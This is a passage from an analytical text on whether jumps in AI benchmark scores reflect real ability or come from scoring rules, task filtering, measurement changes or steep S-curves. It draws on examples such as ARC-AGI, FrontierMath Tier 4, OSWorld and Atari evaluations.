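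Their argument uses the same multiplication. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. As models grow, the probability *p* of getting a token right rises smoothly. If an answer has *L* tokens and all must be right, accuracy is roughly *p* to the power *L*. Researchers can instead score the answer by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or removed to correct it. Its expected value is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For a five-token answer, an increase in *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 59%, while the expected number of errors falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

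Schaeffer and colleagues tested this view on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the researchers required an exact match, the larger models seemed to suddenly gain the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size.

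They also generated more test questions. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts. The small models had scored zero partly because the original tests had too few questions to detect a low success rate.

The rest of their evidence is broader but less direct. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, has 39 preferred scoring measures. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two of these measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives 1 if the model's top-ranked option is correct and 0 otherwise. But this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks those two measures scored. If they scored most of the tasks, they would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause.

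Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. This shows that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump on a published benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

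The arithmetic experiment is also a coarse test of smoothness because it has four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a sudden change inside that gap would be hard to see under any scoring rule.

Edit distance is also flawed because it ignores the size of a numerical error. The sum of 4,318 and 2,565 is 6,883. The answers 6,882 and 1,883 each have one wrong digit, so they get the same partial credit, although one is off by 1 and the other by 5,000. Neither answer is useful to someone who needs the correct sum. Partial credit helps detect progress towards an ability, but the strict score may still measure what people want from the system.

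Later experiments found jumps or thresholds that partial credit does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions during training. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Scores improved from the start on eight sets, but on the other four, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

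For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave the correct option. The threshold did not move. They also tried the Brier score, a squared error computed from the probabilities of all the options, where lower is better. The Brier score began to fall before the threshold, but they did not count this as progress on the task.

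A calculation supports them. On a question with four options, a model that guesses with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its error by lowering its confidence, without learning any answers. This weakens another part of the mirage argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that the jumps in scores for LaMDA, a Google model family, disappear under continuous scoring.

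Still, Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Their result is better evidence that the curve has a real flat stretch at the bottom than that scores jump where that stretch ends.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues disagree with both sides. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a jump or a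 smooth rise, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous error score.

They found the same split on MMLU. They reset the top of a language model with half a billion parameters in 80 random ways and retrained each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing, and others scored close to zero because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. Part of the jump on such a test therefore comes from learning the answer format, which the test's builders chose, rather than the subjects.

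Zhao and colleagues studied typical models, but a best-score curve shows only the most successful one. If each training run has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% with ten runs and 92% with fifty. The date of a jump can therefore depend on luck and on how many people try.

Work since 2025 has not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, accepts that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but finds that others remain, citing splits between random seeds like those Zhao and colleagues reported. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time, and attributes this to a real reorganisation inside the models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, shows how a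 pass mark can make smooth progress look sudden, and recommends checking whether a jump remains when the measure, the prompt or the subset of tasks changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. On this evidence, all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump by itself, and probably often does, but a jump under strict scoring may still be real.

### Tasks chosen because systems fail them

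Builders can also guarantee a low starting score by removing every task that current systems solve. For example, if the best current system answers 400 questions from a pool of 1,000, the builders delete those 400 and publish the other 600. Each new system in this example solves everything its predecessors solved, plus 100 more questions from the pool.

| Share of the original pool solved | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
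|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the published test solved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Steady progress on the pool appears on the published test as a flat line followed by a rise. The flat part lies entirely before the launch, so a chart shows it only if someone goes back and tests the old systems. The first system after the launch scores 17%, because the builders kept many questions that were only slightly too hard for its predecessor. Selection of this kind explains why scores start near zero, but it also predicts that they will rise soon afterwards. It therefore does not explain well why a curve would stay low for years after the test came out.

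Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, used this kind of filter (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Contributors had to try each question on several leading language models before submitting it. A question that needed a written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question went forward if the models on average did worse than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose the final set from these, looking for questions that were clear, closed-ended and hard. The best questions earned prizes from a $500,000 pool.

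At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The highest score was 13.4%, which o3-mini got on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". They explain that models still got some answers right because their output varies between runs, so a model can fail a question during filtering and pass it later. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They also thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The example above gives reason to expect such a quick rise from near zero.

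ARC-AGI-2 started just as low, but its main filter was whether people could solve the tasks. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 participants to attempt candidate tasks in person. A task advanced only if at least two of them solved at least one of its test grids within two tries. This rule removes tasks that are too hard for humans, but by itself it does not predict how well machines will do.

The low scores came from how the builders wrote the tasks. One of their stated goals was to make the tasks resist brute-force program search, which had done well on ARC-AGI-1. They also combined several rules per task, used larger grids and avoided patterns that had appeared before. They put tasks that most participants solved easily into the public training set, which does not count towards the score. Results from May 2025 show that this worked well.

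| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020 winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| the ARChitects (2024 winners) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so by their standard the three systems are tied. The test was designed to resist brute-force search, which can explain why icecuber's program failed. That explains less about o3, which does not search that way and whose score fell just as far, so the extra rules and steps probably mattered more for that model.

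Language models scored poorly on the original ARC for years, but this cannot be because Chollet chose puzzles that those models had failed. He published the puzzles in 2019, before GPT-3 or any of the later models that did badly on them existed.

### How widely the difficulty is spread

As the example of 100 tasks showed, scores can rise sharply when tasks are nearly equal in difficulty, even if the scoring rule and filtering have no effect. Scores can stall when a benchmark has easy and hard tasks but few in between. It is hard to tell whether real benchmarks have these features, because builders seldom know how hard their tasks are for machines until machines begin to solve them.

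The best entry in the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, because different entries solved different tasks. Nearly all the successful entries used some form of brute-force search, and Chollet and colleagues concluded that almost half of the tasks might be solvable by a method that requires little of the reasoning they wanted to test.

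About half of the private set was therefore within reach of simple search in the first year. Most of the rise from 33% at the end of 2023 to 55.5% in November 2024 was below 49%, the share of tasks that at least one 2020 program had already solved. Only o3-preview scored well above that share.

The 49% overstates what the 2020 programs could do, though. Chollet and colleagues described it in their earlier report as what a simple combination of all the entries could achieve, but it counts a task as solved if any entry solved it. A real combined system would have had to pick two answers for each test grid from the output of hundreds of programs, without knowing which were correct. Liukis's 40% with a single brute-force entry is a safer estimate of what the method can do in practice.

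The pooled result is also a problem for the design view. As a group, the 2020 entries had already solved ARC-AGI-1 tasks well beyond the 20% level. A gap in difficulty just above that level would explain why the best score rose so slowly until 2023 even if progress was steady, but slow progress in combining and extending known methods is a more likely reason than a shortage of medium-difficulty tasks.

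### What a comparison of 60 benchmarks adds

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 language benchmarks to test whether those with certain design features saturate sooner than others. They measured saturation with their own index, which is high when the leading models are nearly tied. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, covering its tasks, data and format.

| Expected to saturate sooner | Expected to last longer | What they found |
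|---|---|---|
| Public test data (56) | Private test data (4) | No significant difference |
| English only (44) | Multilingual (16) | English-only sets more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or crowdsourced | Written or chosen by experts | Expert sets less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age |
| Multiple choice and other closed formats (28) | Open-ended answers (31) | No meaningful difference |
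| Older and widely used | Newer or little used | A slight rise with age, not significant; no clear effect of citations after allowing for age |
| Built from templates (14) | Not built from templates (46) | No significant difference |

Expert curation is the only one of these design choices with a visible benefit. Akhtar and colleagues state in their conference abstract that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better, but in the full paper they write only that expert-driven design may help. The more cautious wording is justified because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and few benchmarks of the same age could be compared. They mention ARC-AGI as an expert-curated benchmark that stayed unsaturated for a long time, though systems have since nearly solved its first version.

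Akhtar and colleagues detected no effect from making test data public, which surprised people who expect hidden questions to protect a benchmark. The researchers reject that hypothesis, but with only four private benchmarks in the sample, they could have detected only a very large difference. A safer conclusion is that hiding the data does not guarantee protection. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks between 2020 and 2024, and they could learn a little about the tasks from each score.

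A benchmark's age and its number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Some of the effect of test size comes from the saturation index itself, because its estimate of measurement error shrinks as the test grows. If the best model scores 60% and the fifth-best 56%, going from 400 items to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.94 to 0.72, even though the scores stay the same. A larger test does separate close competitors better, but this is not evidence about whether scores on it will rise smoothly.

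The study is of limited use here mainly because Akhtar and colleagues measured how closely the leading models' scores were bunched at one moment. A benchmark that jumped from 5% to 95% last year can have the same index as one that climbed there over six years. Their hypotheses are about how fast benchmarks saturate, which a single snapshot cannot measure. They recommend that future work follow leaderboards continuously to distinguish temporary plateaus from permanent ones. The study gives some reason to think that design affects how long a benchmark remains useful, but no evidence about which designs produce jumps.

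### Why the jump came when it did

The main objection to the design view is that a fixed design cannot, by itself, explain why scores rose in one year and not in another. The 100 private ARC tasks were the same in 2020 and 2024, and so was the rule that every cell must be right.

Defenders of the design view can answer that design produces the curve only in combination with rising ability. The design sets a threshold, and steadily rising ability crosses it on a particular date. In the example with tasks of nearly equal difficulty, scores leapt when ability passed the difficulty level the builders happened to choose. If they had written slightly harder tasks, the same leap would have come later.

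This answer is sound, but it needs independent evidence that ability was rising during the flat years. Schaeffer and colleagues found such evidence for arithmetic by giving partial credit and asking more questions. For ARC, researchers would have to rescore the failed answers from 2020 to 2023 and check whether those answers were getting closer to the right rule. The steady trend that Ho and colleagues estimated across 38 benchmarks makes hidden progress plausible, but an average over many tests can't show that it happened on ARC.

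The design of the test cannot fully explain Greenblatt's result. Program search raised GPT-4o's ARC score from 5% to 43% under the same scoring rule, so neither a threshold in the test nor steady progress in language models can account for the gain. The test's design may still have made the gain look larger. As a rough comparison, if an ARC task behaved like seven independent steps, the same gain would require the success rate at each step to rise from 65% to 89%.

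## The view that a change in measurement made the curve

Some jumps may come mostly from a rule change between one record and the next. A line joining the two scores mixes the effect of the new rules with any improvement in the systems.

A rerun can separate the two. Suppose system *A* set the old record under rules 1 and system *B* set the new one under rules 2. If someone also runs *A* under rules 2, the rise in the score *S* splits into two parts:

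$$S(B,2)-S(A,1)=\big[S(B,2)-S(A,2)\big]+\big[S(A,2)-S(A,1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from the better system, and the second is the gain from the new rules. Suppose *A* scored 30% with one attempt per task and *B* scored 60% with ten. If *A* scores 50% with ten attempts, then 20 of the 30 percentage points come from the extra attempts. A chart that shows only the 30% and the 60% does not separate the two gains.

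### What can change between two points

Six things commonly differ: the task set, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the budget, the harness, and who runs the test and reports the score. Most of these have changed at some point on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished math problems that Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level math.

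In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored above 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI could not reproduce the figure, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), and by September 2025 no model had reached 25% in Epoch's own tests. GPT-5 came closest, at 24.8%. Including OpenAI's number therefore makes the curve stall for nine months, although Epoch's own results were still rising. Epoch suggests in its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290).

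The number of attempts affects the score because the same model can solve different problems each time it is run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4 and that it solved six of 48 problems each time, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run got it right raises the score from 13% to 17%.

In November 2025, Epoch also raised its limit on the text a model may read and write per problem from 100,000 to 1 million tokens, because models were reaching the old limit more and more often. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with limits far above the usual ones, including 10 million tokens on FrontierMath. Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well past the usual limits. The newer models generally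 scored higher when the limit was large, so a low limit can hide progress as well as lower the score.

They let a model submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs they told it whether each answer was correct. This feedback makes the test easier. They also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and they warn readers not to compare their scores with published ones.

A faulty connection can change a score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to count these as failures. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%, but could have scored as high as 19% with a working connection. The choice of harness can also change a score, even without technical faults. On ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9%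 with another on the same day.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 began with 50 problems, each of which can take a specialist weeks. Epoch published two as samples and tests systems on the other 48, so each problem is worth about two percentage points. A model submits a short program that returns the answer and gets full credit or none.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original problems, limit of 100,000 tokens |
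| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | Web app with search; same score on Epoch's harness |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% (9 of 48) | Limit of 1 million tokens; 3 problems lost to connection errors |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% (15 of 48) | Epoch staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | Harness and tester not recorded |
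| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | Its own tools, no token limit |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (36 of 41) | Corrected problems, limit of 1 million tokens |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40 of 41) | Corrected problems, limit of 1 million tokens |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% (41 of 41) | Corrected problems, limit of 1 million tokens |

The record climbs for ten months and then jumps by 40 points in about a month. The jump coincides with the largest change, Epoch's release of the second version of the test on 12 June 2026. Only the last three rows clearly share the same problems and limit.

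A month earlier, Epoch AI had announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final update addressed errors in 42% of the whole set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems as either corrected (12) or removed (7). That left 43 problems, including the two public samples.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors". Epoch had already found two examples in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, and five model configurations gained a point when Epoch regraded the old answers. The other had an error in the problem statement. Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10%, but only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version.

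Errors of this kind tend to lower scores. In one public problem from the easier tiers, for instance, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one. According to Epoch, the June update raised scores for all models and left their ranking similar.

About 30 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4 were sound. (The exact number is between 29 and 31, depending on whether the two public samples were among those corrected.) If nobody could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score was about 62%, and the 23 problems the co-mathematician solved were about 77% of the attainable total.

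Several systems have scores on both versions, so the two can be compared. Most of these scores are in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, which collected them from a secondary leaderboard. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the score-tracking website LLM Reference, supplies the corrected score for GPT-5 Pro and the original score for GPT-5.5 Pro.

| System | Original score | Solved, as a share of 30 sound problems | Corrected score |
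|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 57% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 63% | 78.0% |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 77% | 75.6% |

The lower ceiling alone predicts the corrected scores of GPT-5 Pro and the co-mathematician almost exactly, but the other two scored about 15 points higher than it predicts. GPT-5.5 Pro gained more than the correction can explain. If it had failed all the faulty problems and then solved all 12 repaired ones, its total would have risen from 19 to 31, but it solved 32. Something else must have differed, perhaps luck between runs or the test conditions, since LLM Reference records neither a harness nor a tester for the earlier score.

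By the same arithmetic, the correction can explain only part of the rise after May. The record rose about 50 points, from 48% in May to 97.6% at the end of August. At most, the correction could have taken the co-mathematician from 23 solved problems to 35 of 41, or 85%, which would account for about three-quarters of the rise. Its reported score on the corrected set, 75.6%, suggests that the correction accounts for a little over half. The remaining 22 points probably come from better systems, especially since GPT-6 Astra worked under a token limit and the co-mathematician's original run did not.

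The measurement view explains the leap in June better than it explains the rest of the curve. On the corrected problems, the best system from before June was GPT-5.5 Pro at 78%, and Claude Fable 5 beat it by 10 points, or four problems. The other 30 points of the leap come from putting scores from two different tests on one chart.

Another suspicion is that OpenAI's models learned the answers to problems the company can see. OpenAI has access to 28 of the original private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Models that had learned the answers should do better on the 28, but Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20.

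### Two scoring rules on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 tests AI agents on long computer tasks that involve several applications. Its published scores include 20.6%, which counts only tasks the agent finished completely, and 72.6%, which includes credit for unfinished tasks. Because the two scores are calculated differently, plotting them on one curve would show a misleading jump of 52 points.

The first OSWorld scored each task as pass or fail, which *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) calls too coarse for long tasks. The second version therefore gives each task its own checkpoints, 27 on average, and awards partial credit for the ones the agent meets. An agent that earns 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on four tasks has a partial score of 80% and a full-completion score of 25%.

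*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both scores for two models. The smaller one got 18.5% for full completion and 48.4% with partial credit, and the larger one got 21.2% and 53.3%. Based on these scores, a system that completes 20.6% of the tasks would score about 52% with partial credit. The scoring rule would then account for roughly 32 of the 52 points between the published scores, and a stronger system or some other difference would account for the other 20. This estimate is based on only two models from one developer, but their scores show that partial credit can add about 30 points without any change to the agent.

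The task set varies too. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on the 82 of 108 tasks that run offline, and counts one task as zero because its setup failed. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate their own running time, records partial scores but counts a task as a success only if it scores 1.00. Anyone who copies a number from papers like these needs to know which tasks and which scoring rule produced it.

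### How Atari testing drifted

The Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 platform, lets learning programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games. Hundreds of papers had used it by the time *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared their procedures. Researchers often set their results against earlier ones without noting that the tests differed.

The platform originally started every game in the same state and always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a program could score well by memorising one good sequence of moves. To prevent this, some researchers started each test game with a random number of idle moves, and others started from positions that human players had reached. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the program's previous move instead of making the new one. If this happens a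 quarter of the time, a sequence of ten moves gets through undisturbed only about 6% of the time. Machado and colleagues applied the rule to training as well as testing, which was later disputed in the case of Go-Explore, a program that trained on the predictable version of the game.

Other differences gave some programs more help than others. Some researchers ended a training game whenever the program lost a life, which taught it that losing lives was bad, while others waited until the game was over. Some tuned their program's settings separately for each game. Early tests also measured training by the number of games, so a program that learned quickly survived longer and got more practice from the same number of games.

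*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) raised a problem that the earlier recommendations had left out, the time limit on each game. Machado and colleagues had stopped each game after 5 minutes, but most of the recent papers allowed 30. In Atlantis, a shooting game, a well-trained program never dies, and its score grows roughly in proportion to time. The same program therefore scores about six times as much under the 30-minute limit without playing any better.

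The verdict on Atlantis depends on the rules for the same reason. Human players set their record scores on Atari games over several hours, and Toromanoff and colleagues point out that nobody could reach those scores in 30 minutes. A program that never dies still falls short of the human record under a 30-minute limit, but it can eventually pass any record if there is no limit. Toromanoff and colleagues stopped games only after 100 hours, 200 times as long as the 30-minute rule allows.

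The choice of human also changed the meaning of a score. Most papers put results on a scale where random play is 0% and a particular human tester is 100%:

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{program}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

Toromanoff and colleagues put the human world records for 58 games on this scale. The median record was about 4,400%, so a program at 200% was far better than the usual tester but still far below the best players. Rainbow, a program that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% by the usual standard, but only 4.2% when the world records were set as the 100% mark.

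They then retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules, which included sticky actions and no information about lost lives, and kept the 30-minute limit. Its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the distance to the world record. That 1.6-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both follow the same procedure. A curve that went from DQN under the strict rules to Rainbow under the loose ones would make the progress look almost twice as large. The comparison is imperfect because Toromanoff and colleagues used their own version of Rainbow, averaged over training games instead of choosing the best version of the program, and trained only once on most games.

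### Old and new systems under one protocol

Many jumps are larger than any plausible effect of the rules. The best score on Path-X went from chance to 88% on the same pictures with the same yes-or-no scoring. Tier 4 is a less obvious example. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the original problems in October 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected ones in August 2026, a rise of 85 points. LLM Reference, using Epoch's data, also lists a score of 19.5% for GPT-5 Pro on the corrected problems. By the formula at the start, the new version of the test accounts for about 7 of the 85 points, and the better model for about 78.

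A lower ceiling takes more points from a strong system than from a weak one, so the correction can explain over half of the rise after May 2026 but only a twelfth of this longer rise. A measurement change that greatly affects one step on a curve may therefore have little effect on its overall shape. Rainbow likewise still led DQN when both were tested under the same rules, although the stricter rules lowered Rainbow's score.

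For such reruns, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of equal budgets, because a newer model may exhaust a low budget before its advantage appears. Rerunning an old test can also favour newer models, because their training data may include material about its tasks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski (2026) tries to avoid this by using 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Every model gets the same problems and the same budget, and no model can have memorised a complete solution, because the literature contains none.

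Some differences are hard to classify even after a rerun. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of the same name, built around Google's Gemini 3.1 models, that divides a problem among several agents, some of which review the others' work. On the original Tier 4 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% with Epoch's standard harness, and the co-mathematician scored 48%. Epoch staff entered the problems, so the developers never saw them.

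The 29-point gain comes from the harness and the unlimited token budget. Anyone tracking the progress of language models would call it a change in measurement, because the underlying model hardly differed. But Google DeepMind built the harness and submitted it as part of its system, just as Greenblatt built a program search around GPT-4o for ARC. Someone comparing whole systems would count the harness as a new method and only the unlimited token budget as a change in measurement.

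## The view that many of these are ordinary S-curves

Many of these curves may be ordinary S-curves, which would not need to be explained by changes in method, design or measurement. A steep S-curve stays near zero for a long time and then rises fast, and if few systems take the test during the rise, the chart shows a sudden jump. On this view, only a stall midway or a staged rise counts as a real departure from the S.

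### How an ordinary S can look like a jump

The logistic formula implies a long flat start. On the log-odds scale, 10% and 90% are 4.4 units apart, and 0.01% and 1% are 4.6 units apart. If ability rises steadily, a score therefore takes slightly longer to climb from 0.01% to 1% than from 10% to 90%. On a test of 100 tasks, the scores during the climb to 1% would be zeros, with perhaps one success near the end. So if a benchmark goes from 10% to 90% in two years, the formula predicts two or more years of near-zero scores beforehand.

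Missing scores make a rise look steeper. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0% in May 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026, and a chart of only those two scores shows a jump of about 82 percentage points. Systems set five other records in between, and with these included, no single step is larger than 25 points. On Path-X the record went straight from chance to 88%, so the curve can't show whether the rise was smooth.

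A stall midway is harder to explain as part of an ordinary S-curve. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so if teams keep trying and the record stays near that level for years, either progress has paused or the test has a gap in difficulty. Failed attempts are needed to show that teams were trying. Chollet and colleagues, for example, list no public ARC competition in 2021, so a flat record that year may partly reflect a lack of attempts.

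### The log-odds test on ARC-AGI-1

If scores follow a single logistic curve, their log-odds plotted against time form a straight line. Dividing 4.4 by the line's slope per year gives the number of years scores take to rise from 10% to 90%. A steeper S-curve makes the line steeper but does not bend it.

| Date | Best score on ARC-AGI-1 | Log-odds | Slope since the previous row (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
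| 2020 | 20% | −1.39 | |
| End of 2023 | 33% | −0.71 | about 0.2 |
| November 2024 | 55.5% | +0.22 | about 1 |

A single logistic curve over time does not fit the scores. At the earlier rate, the score would have been 37% in November 2024 and would not have reached 97.5% until the 2040s, but systems had passed 97.5% by June 2026.

The early scores are also too high to be the flat start of an S-curve. A logistic curve rises at a speed proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at 20% and 0.25 at 50%, where it is steepest. At 20% it is already rising at nearly two-thirds of its top speed, so a record that takes more than three years to go from 20% to 33% cannot be the slow start of a curve that then rises steeply.

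Chance could still account for part of the bend, because the private set has only 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of possible ARC puzzles, the standard errors for a score *p* on *n* tasks are

$$\text{SE of the score}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\qquad\text{SE of its log-odds}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

A score of 33% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, or 0.21 in log-odds. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true rate could be from 24% to 42%. Allowing the same margin for all three scores puts the early slope between 0 and 0.4 a year and the later one between 0.4 and 1.7.

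The bend is probably real. The two slopes differ by a little over two standard errors, which is moderate evidence. This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because all three scores come from the same 100 tasks, and an unusually easy or hard selection would have shifted them all in the same direction. Each score is also the best of many entries, and top scores are usually partly due to luck.

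### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 96%

The view that scores followed an ordinary S-curve is more likely to hold for ARC-AGI-2, because many systems took the test while scores were climbing. The record-holders attempted its semi-private set of 120 tasks. Chollet and colleagues report the score for May 2025, and ARC Prize reports the one for June. Grok 4's 15.9% in July comes from xAI's own tests, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. In Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the ARC Prize Foundation's president explains that the foundation then confirmed xAI's results on tasks the company had not seen.

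The next three records came from systems built around existing models. Jeremy Berman, a researcher at Reflection AI, led the public leaderboard in September with 29.4%, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)* (2025). In December, ARC Prize (2025) listed 54% for a system by the start-up Poetiq that repeatedly revises Gemini 3 Pro's answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that collects up to 29 candidate answers per task and has a model compare the reasoning behind them. It scored 72.9%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in mid-February 2026. The scores from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

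| Date | System | Best score | Log-odds | Slope since the previous row (per year) | Score on a line rising 5.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | o3 and o3-mini | 3.0% | −3.48 | | 6% |
| 5 June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | −2.36 | 18 | 9% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 15.9% | −1.67 | 7.5 | 14% |
| September 2025 | Berman's system | 29.4% | −0.88 | 3.6 | 33% |
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq's system | 54% | +0.16 | 5.5 | 58% |
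| 3 February 2026 | Land's solver | 72.9% | +0.99 | 5.0 | 77% |
| Mid-February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | +1.70 | (days apart) | 79% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | +2.11 | 1.3 | 95% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | +2.51 | 4.9 | 97% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | +2.94 | 2.9 | 99% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | +3.13 | 0.9 | 99.5% |

The last column shows the straight line that best fits the six records from June 2025 to February 2026. It corresponds to an S-curve that rises from 10% to 90% in ten months. All six scores are within 6 points of the line, and the chance error on 120 tasks is as much as 9 points either way in the middle of the scale. The May score also fits, because 3.0% on 120 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. ARC-AGI-2 therefore looks like an ordinary but very steep S-curve over those nine months.

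The table leaves out some well-known scores. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq claimed more than 60% in November and 75% in December, but Poetiq had measured both on the public tasks. The table also omits a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45.1% in November, because ARC Prize's December review lists Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, as the best verified commercial model. Adding the preview would make little difference, since the line is at 52% on that date.

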